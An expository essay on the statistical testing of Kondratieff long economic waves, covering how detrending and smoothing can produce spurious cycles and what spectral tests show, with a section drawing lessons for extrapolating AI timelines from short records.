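# What the statistical testing of long economic waves teaches about extrapolating AI timelines

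## Long economic waves and extrapolated AI timelines

A long wave, or Kondratieff wave, is a proposed cycle of about 40 to 60 years in which economic growth speeds up and then slows, or prices rise and then fall. The faster half is the upswing, the slower half the downswing, and the year when one changes to the other is a turning point. Economists have argued since the 1920s over whether such waves exist.

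An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level, often transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many timelines are extrapolated, which means the forecaster fits a curve to past measurements and extends it until it crosses a threshold. Long-wave economists also found a pattern in a short record and used it to predict dates, and their critics have had a century to work out how this method can fail.

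### Kondratieff's claim

Nikolai Kondratieff (1892–1938) directed the Conjuncture Institute in Moscow, which monitored business conditions in the Soviet Union and the main capitalist economies. He set out the idea of long cycles in 1922 and supported it with data in papers of 1925 and 1926. According to *On Some Aspects of the History of Long-Wave Dynamics Research*, a history from the theory's supporters, economists had noticed the long swing in prices before Kondratieff was born, and the Dutch statistician Jacob van Gelderen wrote about it in 1913. Kondratieff added a worked-out theory and a large body of data to support it.

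He used 25 series: ten French, eight English, four American, one German and two for the whole world. They covered wholesale prices, wages, interest rates, foreign trade, bank deposits and the output or consumption of a few goods such as coal, iron and lead. The longest ran from the 1780s to the 1920s. He removed a fitted trend from some series and smoothed what was left, and used the raw figures for the others.

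Kondratieff dated the troughs in English wholesale prices to 1789, 1849 and 1896, and the peaks to 1814, 1873 and 1920. *Are Long Waves 50 Years?* (Hecht, 2023) lists these dates alongside newer estimates. Kondratieff's dates cover two complete waves and the upswing of a third, so for this series "about fifty years" is an average of four intervals: 60 and 47 years between troughs, and 59 and 47 years between peaks. In the Moscow debate of 1926, his colleague S. A. Pervushin remarked that two and a half cycles were too few to support or refute Kondratieff's estimate.

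Kondratieff called the existence of the waves very probable. He held that they arise inside the capitalist economy, and that wars, gold discoveries, new techniques and the opening of new territories are products of the waves rather than outside shocks that start them. *The Long Wave* (van Ewijk, 1981) describes the underlying mechanism as the periodic replacement of capital goods that last 40 to 60 years.

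Kondratieff lost his post in 1928, and the Soviet state imprisoned and later executed him. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter brought his idea to a wide audience by helping to arrange an English translation in 1935 and naming the waves after him in *Business Cycles* (1939). Schumpeter attributed the waves to surges of innovation. He drew economic life as the sum of three sine curves, with lengths of about 3, 9 and 57 years, but Hecht notes that he never measured how well the curves matched any actual data series. The economist Simon Kuznets criticized this omission in a 1940 review.

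A few years later, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, Schumpeter used this regularity to play down the slump of 1929–1932, arguing that depressions so severe had come "roughly once in every 55 years". His precedent was the slump of the 1870s. The interval between the two slumps matched, but American industrial production fell by 44.7% from peak to trough after 1929, compared with 14.8% in the 1870s.

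### Variation, regular cycles and self-generated cycles

The phrase "long waves exist" can mean three things of very different strength, and writers on both sides have run them together.

The weakest claim is variation, meaning that growth was faster in some periods than in others. Rosenberg (1994), in *Technological innovation and long waves*, treats this as beyond doubt for anyone who has looked at capitalist economies over long periods. Variation alone supports no forecast, because knowing that the economy did well in the 1950s and badly in the 1930s doesn't help predict how it will do in the 2030s.

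A regular cycle is variation that recurs at a roughly constant interval. If the cycle is real, a forecaster can count forward from the last turning point without knowing what causes it. But this method is useless if the apparent cycle arose by chance, and a short record may not be enough to tell. Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, compares the long-wave researcher to a gambler at a roulette wheel. The wheel may produce a striking run of one number in an evening. The run is a real pattern in the past spins, but it need not have a cause or happen again.

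Kondratieff believed that long waves were endogenous, meaning that each phase of the cycle brings on the next. Bieshaar and Kleinknecht (1984) explain in *Kondratieff Long Waves In Aggregate Output?* that waves generated by the economy itself should recur, so knowledge of them has some value for prediction, whereas waves driven by outside events are unique historical episodes that need not repeat. Even with an endogenous theory, we may be able to predict that a downswing will follow the upswing but not when. Schumpeter wrote that nothing in his model implied a constant period, since the length of each cycle depended on the particular innovations that carried it. Silverberg observes that Schumpeter still used the three fixed lengths throughout the book.

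A regular cycle lets us forecast when the next phase will come, and a self-generated cycle lets us forecast at least which phase it will be. Kondratieff claimed that long waves were both regular and self-generated, and critics pressed him hardest on their causes. The long rises in prices coincide with wars, and their peaks follow the Napoleonic Wars, then the American Civil War and the Franco-German War, then the First World War. Kondratieff answered that the wars were themselves effects of the waves, since rapid growth heightens the struggle for markets and raw materials. Van Ewijk points out that the Second World War, which Kondratieff could not have foreseen, does not fit this answer because it followed the long slump of the 1920s and 1930s.

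### Which waves economists accept

Whether the long wave failed its statistical tests depends on which economic variable is supposed to move in waves.

Most economists accept that prices moved in long swings until about 1940. Bieshaar and Kleinknecht wrote in 1984 that nobody seriously questioned long waves in price and monetary series, but that several authors had considerable doubts about waves in industrial output and national product. Eklund had surveyed the literature in *Long Waves in the Development of Capitalism?* (1980) and reached a similar but harsher conclusion. Eklund argued that the price swings are compatible with outside causes alone, that no wave in production has been demonstrated, and that the turning points are specific historical events that social scientists should study one by one.

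Kondratieff had only a handful of physical series, so his case for long waves in output depended on the assumption that prices and production move together over the long run. Van Ewijk tested this assumption for four countries up to 1930 by regressing growth in wholesale prices on growth in industrial production, after smoothing both with a nine-year average. In Britain and France the relation was weak and *negative*. Prices tended to grow more slowly when production grew faster, and production accounted for only 11% of the variation in price growth in Britain and 7% in France. In the United States there was practically no relation. Prices tracked output reasonably well only in Germany, where production accounted for 59% of the variation. A price wave is therefore poor evidence for an output wave, and peaks and troughs dated from prices cannot safely be used to date anything else.

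Solomou (1988), in *Phases of Economic Growth, 1850–1973*, examined growth directly in Britain, France, Germany, the United States and the world economy. He found major breaks in the pace of growth but no long-wave pattern in them. The swings had irregular lengths and sizes, and he attributed them to shocks and to poorer countries catching up with richer ones.

The theory still has defenders, for output as well as prices. Hecht reanalysed Kondratieff's own figures with an unobserved components model, which estimates the trend and several cycles of different lengths at the same time and lets each of them drift. The long cycles averaged 49.3 years over 16 series. Those for English and French coal, iron and lead lasted about 40 to 50 years, and Hecht also reads the estimates as evidence that the cycles sustain themselves. The method is better than Kondratieff's, but the data cover largely the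 same two and a half waves. Hecht also tested English prices from before 1790. The general wholesale index gave a cycle of roughly fifty years, though the data cover only about one and a half such cycles, and estimates from wheat prices ranged from 16 to 40 years. *Wavelet Estimation of Kondratieff Waves* also defends the theory, using a technique that allows a cycle's length to change over time, and its findings extend to world output. Its opening pages describe the theory as still highly controversial.

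### Trends, cycles and curves of growth

Both debates use a small stock of statistical ideas, and invented numbers are enough to introduce them.

A trend is the long-run direction of a series. If an index starts at 100 and gains one point a year, its trend stands at 136 after 36 years. A cycle is a repeating movement around the trend. If the cycle adds 5 points in year 12, subtracts 5 in year 36 and adds 5 again in year 60, the index reads 117, 131 and 165 in those years. The index never falls, and the downswing shows up only as slower growth, with a gain of 14 points from year 12 to year 36 and 34 points from year 36 to year 60. Long waves in output would have to look like this in a growing economy. Noise is whatever is left over and has no pattern, such as a coin toss each year that adds or removes 3 points. The analyst sees only the total and has to guess the three parts.

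Exponential growth has a constant growth rate and therefore a constant doubling time. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every 40 years reaches 2 in year 40, 4 in year 80 and 16 in year 160.

Superexponential growth is growth whose rate rises over time. If a quantity grows by 1% a year in one decade, 2% a year in the next and 3% a year in the third, the doubling time at the current rate falls from about 70 years to 35 and then 23. The quantity gets large quickly but is finite on any given date.

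Hyperbolic growth is the special case in which the growth rate rises with a power of the level already reached. The growth rate is *k* × *y*^*b*, where *y* is the level and *k* and *b* are positive constants. If *b* were zero, growth would be exponential. If *b* is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the level doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and reaches 2 in year 40 will reach 4 in year 60, 8 in year 70 and 16 in year 75. The infinite series of doubling times (40, 20, 10, 5 and so on) adds up to 80 years, so the curve *y* = 80 / (80 − *t*), where *t* is the number of years since the start, goes to infinity in year 80. This is called a finite-time singularity. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the curve must stop describing the world by then.

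The exponential and hyperbolic examples agree exactly in years 0 and 40. In year 20 they differ by 6%, which a modest amount of noise would hide. But the exponential reaches 16 in year 160 and the hyperbolic in year 75. A forecaster with only the first 40 years of data would have little basis for choosing between these dates, which are 85 years apart.

### Overfitting and out-of-sample tests

Overfitting means fitting a model to the random variation in a sample, so that it describes the past well and predicts badly. Suppose a quantity that stays close to 10 gives four readings of 10, 11, 9 and 10. A flat line at 10 misses two of them by one point. A cubic curve, which has four adjustable numbers, can pass through all four exactly, but because it has fitted the noise, it predicts 20 for the next reading and 45 for the one after.

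The general remedy is an out-of-sample test, which checks a model against data not used to build it. If the fifth reading is 11, the flat line is off by one and the cubic by nine, which settles the choice between them. A good fit to the first four readings could not have done so. Silverberg similarly complains that in long-wave research, without a convincing argument for one form of trend, a researcher who removes a flexible enough curve can produce almost any long cycle from the remainder.

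A forecaster with a daily series can quickly test a forecast by holding back a month of data, but each new complete observation of a fifty-year cycle takes fifty years. Extending the intervals between Kondratieff's peaks in English prices forward from 1920 puts the next peak between 1967 and 1979. Growth in rich countries did slow in the 1970s, and the coincidence revived interest in the theory. But the prices on which that prediction was based kept rising.

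### What AI forecasters extrapolate

AI forecasters extrapolate several quantities. Some use the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks, measured in a skilled human's working time, that an AI model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Others use scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, or the computing power that developers spend on training their largest models. Economists and historians of growth have fitted curves to world economic output, sometimes over thousands of years, with AI as a candidate for the next acceleration.

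Few of these forecasters claim to see a cycle, but they share a procedure and its weak points with the long-wave economists. Both have fewer independent observations than their data suggest. Kondratieff's English price series had well over a hundred annual values but covered only two and a half waves. A chart of AI progress may include dozens of models, but models released within a few years of one another share methods, hardware and sometimes developers, and all belong to a single historical episode. The forecaster must also choose a curve, and the choice between constant and rising growth can change the forecast more than any refinement of the data. The procedure also produces a date, which many forecasters have found hard to resist. Bieshaar and Kleinknecht noted that a mechanical reading of the long wave would predict a revival of the world economy between the late 1980s and the middle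 1990s, but they declined to make that forecast.

The distinction between variation, regularity and self-generation also applies to AI forecasts, with some adjustment. Variation here means that AI systems have improved, which nobody disputes. Regularity means that they improve with a steady doubling time, and a forecaster may extend that trend without explaining it. Self-generation means that better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which is the usual reason for choosing a superexponential curve. Each claim needs its own evidence. AI forecasters have a clear advantage over Kondratieff in getting it, because new models appear every few months and a trend can visibly fail within a year or two.

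## How detrending and smoothing can create cycles

Kondratieff could not see waves in the raw figures for most of his series. English coal output and French foreign trade grew so much in the nineteenth century that the growth hides any slower movement around it. He therefore removed a trend and smoothed what remained, and the waves he reported in these series appear in the processed figures. Statisticians have since shown that the same kind of processing can produce waves from data that contain none.

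### Kondratieff's procedure

In *A gazdasági fejlődés hosszú hullámai*, the Hungarian translation of his main paper, Kondratieff sorted his series into two groups. Wholesale prices had little or no long-run trend, so he used them as they stood. Most of the other series had a trend, usually upward, and he put these through four steps:

1. He divided the figures by population where he could, though not for wages or interest rates.
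2. He fitted a smooth curve by least squares, the method that picks the curve with the smallest total of squared gaps between curve and data. He used straight lines, quadratics (which bend one way) and cubics (which can bend one way and then the other).
3. He subtracted the curve from the data, which left the deviations.
4. He replaced each deviation with the average of nine: the deviation itself, the four before it and the four after. Ordinary business cycles last about nine years, and he wanted them out of the way.

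He then read the long waves off the smoothed line, although the turning points he published came from the unsmoothed figures.

Kondratieff's trend curve for French foreign trade per head from 1827 to 1913 was 146.39 + 3.46*t* + 0.006*t*², where *t* is time in years, the middle term is a steady yearly gain and the last is a slight acceleration. Hecht re-estimated this curve with modern software and got the same three numbers, and got close to Kondratieff's results for most of the other curves. Kondratieff and his staff did the arithmetic well, so any fault lies in the method.

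The weak point is the choice of curve. Hecht's list of the equations shows that Kondratieff removed a cubic from English government bond prices but a straight line from French ones, and a cubic from the wages of English cotton workers but a straight line from those of English farm labourers. Kondratieff said he had avoided curves of very high degree and that the right curve was hard to find over a century or more. He conceded that his curves might not match the economy's real long-run development, and left that question for later work.

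George Garvy, an American economist who read the Russian debate in the original, objected in 1943 that these trend curves had no stated meaning. Without a reason why English bonds should follow a cubic and French bonds a line, nobody can say what a deviation from either curve measures. In his later encyclopedia entry, *Kondratieff, N. D.*, Garvy concluded that the waves came at least partly from the statistical technique, that many of the turning points were arbitrary, and that the data were too limited. D. I. Oparin, whom Garvy thought perhaps the ablest of Kondratieff's Soviet opponents, had already objected in Moscow to removing the trends by least squares.

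The choice of trend curve can greatly change the length of the cycles left after detrending. Arthur Burns's *Frickey on Time Series* (1944), a review of the statistician Edwin Frickey's work, describes a comparison of 23 trend curves for the same pig iron production series. The average length of the remaining cycles ranged from three or four years to 40 or 45 years.

### What a nine-year average does to a wave

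A moving average treats waves of different lengths differently. If a wave repeats every *P* years, a nine-year average multiplies its height by

sin(9π/*P*) / (9 sin(π/*P*)).

Statisticians call this factor the gain. A nine-year wave has a gain of zero, because any nine consecutive years contain one complete cycle and its highs and lows cancel. Nine years cover less than a fifth of a fifty-year wave, so the nine values are nearly equal and the average keeps 95% of the wave's height. It keeps 70% of a 20-year wave and 30% of a 12-year wave. A six-year wave has a gain of −22%, so the average shrinks it to about a fifth of its height and turns its peaks into troughs.

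The nine-year average did what Kondratieff wanted and would hardly damage a real fifty-year wave. But it also weakens short waves more than long ones in data that have no particular wave. White noise, a series of unrelated random numbers, contains waves of every length in equal strength. After a nine-year average, about nine-tenths of the remaining variation is in waves longer than nine years, and a chart shows a line of rounded swings. If the noise is normally distributed, the smoothed line rises through its mean about once every 13 years.

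Smoothing alone therefore makes waves out of noise, but they are far too short to pass for Kondratieff's.

### Slutsky's lottery numbers

Eugen Slutsky, the first economist to publish such an experiment, worked for Kondratieff at the Conjuncture Institute. In 1927 the institute's journal, which had published Kondratieff's 1925 paper, printed Slutsky's study of how random events add up to waves. An expanded English version, *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes*, appeared in 1937.

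Slutsky took the last digits of the numbers drawn in a government lottery, a series with no pattern, and added them up ten at a time: digits 1 to 10, then 2 to 11, and so on. He laid 126 consecutive sums over an index of English business cycles for 1855 to 1877, and the two lines rose and fell together closely. The match means little, because he had more than a thousand sums to choose from and gave them their own scale. The important result is that adding up patternless digits produced waves.

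They did so because adjacent sums share nine of their ten digits, which gives a correlation of 0.9. Sums five places apart share half their digits, and sums ten or more places apart share none. A run of high digits therefore raises a whole stretch of sums before it drops out, so the line rises and falls gradually.

Slutsky also found that waves produced by chance can stay nearly regular for several cycles before the regularity breaks down and a different rhythm may take over. This is a problem for anyone arguing from two and a half waves, because his random series sometimes produced short runs of evenly spaced peaks.

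Barnett (2006), in *Chancing an interpretation*, separates two readings of the experiment that economists have often confused. The summing can happen in the analyst's data processing, which makes the waves artefacts, or in the economy itself. Slutsky's own example of the second was a harvest, which depends on many days of rain. Waves of this kind would be real movements in output or prices, but they would have no periodic cause, so counting forward from the last peak would predict nothing. Barnett stresses that Slutsky showed only that random causes *could* produce business cycles, and Slutsky knew it. Slutsky also didn't dismiss his director's waves, and listed "long waves embracing decades" among the facts that needed explaining.

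The British statistician Udny Yule arrived at similar results independently, and statisticians call the appearance of cycles in summed or averaged random numbers the Slutsky–Yule effect. In Yule's 1927 model, cycles arise without any averaging by the analyst. Each value depends on the two before it plus a random shock, and the resulting cycles are regular enough to suggest a mechanical origin (Pollock 2014, *Cycles, Syllogisms and Semantics*). For example, each value might be 1.6 times the last value, minus 0.8 times the one before, plus a random number. Without the random numbers, this series would swing with a period of about 13.6 steps and die away. The random numbers keep it swinging but make the swings vary in height and length. A pendulum that someone knocks at random moments behaves similarly.

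Yule's cycle is genuine in one sense, because the rule that links each value to the previous two has a built-in period. But each shock slightly shifts the timing of the next peak, so turning points further ahead are harder to forecast.

### Kuznets's long swings

Simon Kuznets, later a critic of Schumpeter, read Slutsky's paper in Russian and repeated the experiment. According to Barnett, he reported in 1929 that random series without cycles acquired them when summed or averaged. He noticed that a single extreme value raises or lowers every average that includes it, and that this is enough to create a swing. He concluded that if business cycles arose this way, the whole discussion of their causes would be superfluous.

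Kuznets later reported long swings of about twenty years in economic growth, and in 1968 the econometrician E. Philip Howrey traced them to Kuznets's data processing. Kuznets had taken a five-year moving average, then subtracted each smoothed value from the one ten years later to measure growth over a decade. Together, these seemingly harmless steps emphasize cycles of about twenty years.

Most of the effect comes from the subtraction. In a twenty-year wave, points ten years apart are half a cycle apart, so when one is at a peak the other is in a trough, and the difference between them is twice the wave's amplitude. In a ten-year wave, the two points are at the same stage and the difference is zero. In very long waves, the difference is small because the wave changes little in ten years. The five-year average then reduces the short waves that remain.

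Pollock's slides for the same paper give the formula for the combined effect of the two operations. Together they multiply the height of a twenty-year wave by about 1.8, which more than triples its variance, and they cancel a ten-year wave. When Pollock applied them to white noise, they produced long swings.

Howrey's case is worse for a researcher than Slutsky's, because the processing amplified waves of about the length that Kuznets reported, rather than only removing short waves and leaving long ones.

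### Random walks and fitted trends

White noise is a poor model of most economic data. A random walk, in which each value is the last value plus a random step, is a better one, because a country's output this year starts from its output last year. A random walk has no cycle and no level to which it tends to return, but it may drift a long way up or down.

Nelson and Kang (1981) showed in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* that when an analyst mistakes this drift for a trend and removes a straight line, the deviations look strongly cyclical. Their spectrum, which shows how much of the variation belongs to waves of each length, has a single peak at a wavelength 0.83 times the length of the sample, whatever that length is. Fifty years of data therefore give a cycle of about 42 years, and a hundred years give one of about 83. Nelson and Kang's simulations suggested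 that correlation between the steps made little difference.

The cycle grows with the sample because a random walk has no characteristic scale. Pollock explains that any segment of a random walk, suitably stretched, has the same statistical properties as any other. The trend line passes through the middle of the data, so the walk must move from one side of it to the other and back within whatever window the analyst has chosen.

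Kondratieff's longest series with a fitted trend, English wholesale prices from 1780 to 1914, has 135 annual values. For a series of that length, Nelson and Kang's fraction gives a spurious cycle of 112 years, about twice as long as a long wave. So removing a straight line from a random walk does not by itself explain why Kondratieff found fifty-year cycles.

Most of his series were shorter, however, and he removed curves from most of them. Pollock credits Nelson and Kang and an earlier paper by Chan and colleagues (1977) with finding that removing either a straight line or a polynomial curve leaves major cycles whose length depends on the length of the sample. A curve removes more of the slowest movements than a line does, so the cycle it leaves is shorter. Calculating the expected strength of each wavelength in a long random walk after a least-squares fit gives a cycle length of 0.82 of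 the sample for a straight line (close to Nelson and Kang's figure), about 0.60 for a quadratic and about 0.48 for a cubic. For 135 years of data, a quadratic would leave a cycle of 81 years and a cubic one of 65.

The table applies these fractions to eleven of Kondratieff's series. The last column gives the average cycle that Hecht obtained by repeating Kondratieff's fitting and smoothing.

| Series | Years | Trend removed | Cycle expected from a random walk | Cycle in Hecht's replication |
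|---|---|---|---|---|
| English coal output per head | 1855–1917 | quadratic | 38 | 38 |
| English lead output per head | 1855–1920 | quadratic | 40 | 44 |
| French coal consumption per head | 1827–1913 | cubic | 42 | 40 |
| English iron output per head | 1839–1914 | quadratic | 46 | 43 |
| English government bonds | 1816–1922 | cubic | 51 | 52 |
| English cotton wages | 1807–1913 | cubic | 51 | 41 |
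| French foreign trade | 1827–1913 | quadratic | 52 | 47 |
| English wholesale prices | 1780–1914 | cubic | 65 | 56 |
| English foreign trade | 1802–1914 | quadratic | 68 | 58 |
| French government bonds | 1814–1922 | line | 90 | 52 |
| English farm wages | 1789–1913 | line | 104 | 49 |

For each of the nine series from which Kondratieff removed a curve, the length of the cycle his method found is within about ten years of what it would be expected to find in a random walk. For the four physical series at the top, which provided much of his evidence for waves in output, the difference is at most four years. This doesn't prove that the output waves are artefacts, because a real 45-year wave in a 75-year record would give much the same figures, and individual random walks scatter widely around the expected length. But the method would find cycles of about this length even if the data contained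 no waves.

The two series fitted with straight-line trends are evidence against this explanation, because random walks of their length should have shown cycles of 90 to 104 years, and Hecht found cycles of about fifty years in both. Kondratieff observed that wages and interest rates moved nearly in step with commodity prices, and the swings in commodity prices are visible in the raw index without any detrending. So the objection is strong for output and weak for prices. Economists' disagreement about the waves is also mainly about output.

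Lubomir Ivanov reached a similar conclusion in a Bulgarian-language critique of Kondratieff's thesis, which examined the trends in 14 series. Ivanov argues that Kondratieff's detrending method and nine-year average can both produce spurious long cycles.

Later researchers have used better tools than the nine-year average, but they still have to choose a trend. Reijnders (2004), in *The Macro-dynamics of the Dutch Economy 1800-1913*, found a long wave in Dutch output, with troughs around 1815 and 1863 and peaks in 1838 and 1888. Reijnders had first removed a trend whose growth rate falls from about 1.8% a year to 1.5% in 1844 and then climbs to 2.6%. Like a cubic, that trend bends one way and then the other. If it removes about as much slow variation as a cubic, a random walk over the same 114 years would be expected to show a cycle of about 55 years, compared with the 48 to 50 that Reijnders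 found. Hecht's unobserved components model avoids subtracting a fixed curve first, but Hecht still had to specify how flexible each trend could be, and chose different settings for wholesale prices in England, France and the United States.

### Pollock's reply

Pollock thinks that economists drew the wrong lesson from these results. A filter, a rule that replaces each value with a weighted sum of its neighbours, changes the height of the waves at each length and may shift them in time, but it cannot add a wave that the data lack. White noise already contains waves of every length, and Slutsky's ten-item sum suppressed the short ones. Pollock tolerates saying that a filter "induced" cycles in the cases of Slutsky and Kuznets, where the processing strongly favoured a narrow range of lengths, but not in the case of the filters that econometricians commonly use now.

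Pollock accepts that removing a straight line from a random walk leaves spurious cycles, so detrending creates cycles in economic data only if the data are random walks. He denies that they are, because output runs into limits of capacity and labour, and it recovers from slumps because firms and consumers want to expand. On his view, a straight line through the logarithms of British consumption from 1955 to 1994 is a sensible benchmark of constant growth, and the deviations from it are ordinary booms and slumps.

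Pollock also defends the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard way of drawing a slowly bending trend, which many economists have accused of creating business cycles. The filter moves part of the business cycle into the trend and leaves the rest smaller and more even. He argues that those fluctuations were already in the data, so critics can say at most that the filter gives them a "spurious regularity". That is a large concession for long waves, because Kondratieff's supporters have relied on the waves' regularity, not just on the presence of ups and downs.

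The defence works much better for business cycles than for long waves. Pollock writes that the resemblance to a detrended random walk begins to break down when the data contain more than two or three major cycles. Seven-year business cycles pass that threshold in about two decades, but fifty-year waves take well over a century, which is longer than most of Kondratieff's series.

For a forecaster, it also matters little whether the processing created a wave or picked one out of the noise. The waves in Slutsky's smoothed lottery digits were, in Pollock's sense, already in the digits, but nobody could have used them to predict the next draw.

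### Running the procedure on series with no cycle

Slutsky, Kuznets, and Nelson and Kang all used the same basic check. They processed data that they knew contained no cycle and examined the results. Anyone who claims to have found a cycle can do this on a computer in an afternoon.

For English coal output, a researcher would generate several thousand random walks of 63 years, with the same average growth as the real series and steps about as large as its yearly changes. The researcher would then process each one in the same way as the real series, by removing a quadratic trend, taking a nine-year average and applying the same rule for picking out peaks and troughs. This gives a distribution of the cycle lengths and heights that arise by chance. If the wave in the real data is no larger or more regular than most of the waves in the random walks, it is not evidence of a cycle. Deciding how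 far outside the distribution a wave must lie to count as evidence requires significance tests, which have their own problems.

The check has to repeat the researcher's choices. Someone who tried a linear, a quadratic and a cubic trend and kept the one that gave the clearest wave must do the same for every artificial series. Otherwise the comparison will overstate the evidence for a wave in the real data.

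The choice of artificial series also affects the answer. White noise is too easy a test for economic data, because a nine-year average turns it into waves of about 13 years, and a fifty-year wave will stand out against them. Random walks are a harder test, and Pollock would say too hard for an economy that tends to return to its path. Statistical tests rarely settle whether an economy does this or follows a random walk. Pollock simulated 50,000 random walks of 60 steps, counted how often each crossed a line fitted through it, and judged that such counts have only a limited ability to distinguish a random walk from a truly cyclical process. It is therefore sensible to try several kinds of artificial series and report which ones the wave stands out against.

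A second run can show whether the procedure would detect a real cycle. The researcher adds a fifty-year wave of known height to the artificial series and counts how often the procedure finds it. If the procedure finds a wave of about the same length and height with or without the added one, its results for coal or iron can't show whether those series contain a real wave.

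## Spectral tests for a fifty-year cycle

A wave seen in a smoothed chart depends on how the data were smoothed. Spectral analysis, which needs no moving average, splits a series into sine waves of different lengths and measures how much of the variation each accounts for. Kondratieff's colleagues at the Moscow Conjuncture Institute knew the mathematics. *Beyond Random Causes*, a history of its use there, traces how it reached the institute through the American economist Henry L. Moore and eventually led to Slutsky's 1927 paper. Most spectral tests of Kondratieff's claim, however, date from the late 1970s or later.

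### The periodogram and the length of the record

The basic tool is the periodogram. Take a series of *T* annual values *y*₁ to *y*_*T*, with the average already subtracted. For a wave that completes exactly *k* full turns within the record, the researcher computes two sums:

*a*_*k* = (2/*T*) Σ *y*_*t* cos(2π*kt*/*T*)

*b*_*k* = (2/*T*) Σ *y*_*t* sin(2π*kt*/*T*)

The wave's intensity is then (*T*/2)(*a*_*k*² + *b*_*k*²). We need two sums because the wave may be at any point of its cycle when the record begins. If the data rise and fall in step with the wave, the products are mostly positive and the sum is large; otherwise, positive and negative products cancel.

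For example, the eight annual values 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 repeat every four years, so they complete two cycles. For *k* = 2, the cosine sum is zero, the sine sum gives *b* = 1, and the intensity is 4, which equals the series' total sum of squares. For *k* = 1, both sums are zero. The periodogram has a single spike at four years.

The length of the record determines which waves a researcher can tell apart. *A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics* (Korotayev and Tsirel, 2010) uses 137 annual growth rates of world output, from 1871 to 2007. Waves that complete one, two, three and four cycles in 137 years have periods of 137, 68.5, 45.7 and 34.3 years. A 52-year wave completes 2.6 cycles, so its period falls between 45.7 and 68.5 years. If the record contained only a perfect 52-year wave, its periodogram would show about three-fifths of the variation at 45.7 years, about a fifth at 68.5,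 and the rest spread over other periods.

A researcher can also put 52 years straight into the formula, and repeating this for every period gives a smooth curve with a peak near 52. The curve looks more precise than it is, because a record cleanly separates two waves only if one completes at least one more cycle than the other. A 137-year record separates a 52-year wave only from waves shorter than about 38 years or longer than about 84, and waves between those lengths merge with it into one broad hump.

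*A Wavelet Investigation of Periodic Long Swings in the Economy* (Focacci, 2023) lists three minimums from the literature for the number of repetitions needed to establish a cycle, which are three, seven and ten. A series that starts in 1871 will contain three 52-year waves at the end of 2026, seven in 2234 and ten in 2390. The economist Murray Rothbard, a critic cited in *A Hard-Science Approach to Kondratieff's Economic Cycle* (2024), argued that the cycle looks regular for at most three and a half periods.

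To fit more long waves into each series, Davies (1995), in *Long Cycles with particular reference to Kondratieffs*, used much older data on tin production, population and deaths in battle. The series covered almost 500 to 837 years, enough for about ten waves or more in each. Davies tested the hypothesis that the waves do not exist and could not fully accept it, because there were weak signs of cycles in a band of 48 to 60 years. The signs of a cycle of about 26 years were stronger. Such long series also mix very different economies, since the uses of tin changed greatly over the centuries, and they provide little evidence about modern output.

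### Prices, output and the choice of trend

Thomas Kuczynski ran one of the early spectral tests in 1978. According to Korotayev and Tsirel, he used world data for 1850 to 1976 on farm output, exports, industrial production, total production, inventions and innovations. He thought the results seemed to support the long wave, but conceded that the sixty-year cycle he saw might be random. He did not formally test its significance, and his data covered just over two cycles of that length.

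Van Ewijk's regressions had already shown that prices and production were only loosely connected. A year later, *A Spectral Analysis of the Kondratieff-Cycle* (Van Ewijk 1982) applied spectral methods to price and volume series for Britain, France, Germany and the United States. It also used cross-spectral analysis, which shows whether two series move together at each wavelength. The results seemed to confirm a Kondratieff cycle in prices but contradicted a simultaneous one in output.

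Haustein and Neuwirth's *Long Waves in World Industrial Production, Energy Consumption, Innovations, Inventions, and Patents* (1982), published the same year, tested a much longer record. Its industrial production series has 240 annual values, enough for almost five long waves, although the part before 1850 comes from an index of British industry. They found no fifty-year cycle in any single series, only weak ones between pairs of series. For example, industrial production followed an index of major innovations by 21 years, with a coherence of 0.40. Coherence works like a correlation at one wavelength, with 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect one, and they remarked that 0.40 was not very high. They had compared fourteen pairs, so a few middling values are unsurprising.

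Their negative result for the single series is weaker than it looks, because the way they removed trends could also have removed a real long wave before the test began. They split each growing series into periods and fitted a separate line to each. For American patents the periods were 1790–1850, 1851–1930, 1931–1947 and 1948–1976. Subtracting a line fitted to only 17 or 29 years takes out most of any fifty-year swing that passes through them.

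*Empirical indication of economic long waves in aggregate production* (1989) reports the opposite result for Denmark, a wave of 50 to 60 years in more than 160 years of output. To get a series that fluctuated around a stable level, the study had to take logarithms and then remove a quadratic trend, which means Danish growth had on average been faster than exponential. It also found that output at current prices peaked about ten years after output at fixed prices, so inflation carried on well into the following stagnation.

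Removing a quadratic trend can create a spurious cycle, as the last section showed. In a 160-year random walk, that cycle would be expected to last about 96 years, far longer than the Danish one, so the simplest version of this objection doesn't fit. But individual random walks vary widely around that figure, and the Danish record covers only about three waves.

### Metz and Diebolt

In 1992 the German economic historian Rainer Metz reported long waves in the output of eight European countries from 1850 to 1979, and in Bieshaar and Kleinknecht's index of world production from 1780 to 1979. Korotayev and Tsirel note that he renounced these findings in 1998 and again in 2006.

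Metz changed his view of the trend. His 1992 analysis treated the trend and the long wave as distinct movements that a well-designed filter could separate. He then took up stochastic trends, which random shocks push permanently up or down. A review of his later book, *Trend, Cycles and Chance*, calls the contrast with traditional explanations fundamental, because chance now plays the central role. If a war or a bad decade permanently shifts the path of output, a few such shifts can look like one and a half waves even if there is no underlying cycle. *Do Kondratieff waves exist?* (Metz 2011) illustrates the effect of such breaks on British output per head from 1830 to 2006.

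In the same article, Metz followed Kondratieff's procedure of removing a quadratic trend and smoothing with a nine-year average, then computed a periodogram of the result. *Spurious Periodicities in Cliometric Series* (Kufenko 2016) reports that it showed a clear cycle of 37 years, which is shorter than any long wave should be. Focacci points out, however, that Metz analysed only one of Kondratieff's series. Hecht's later estimates for a larger set of them average about 49 years, so the 37-year figure is stronger evidence that the waves are irregular than that they don't exist.

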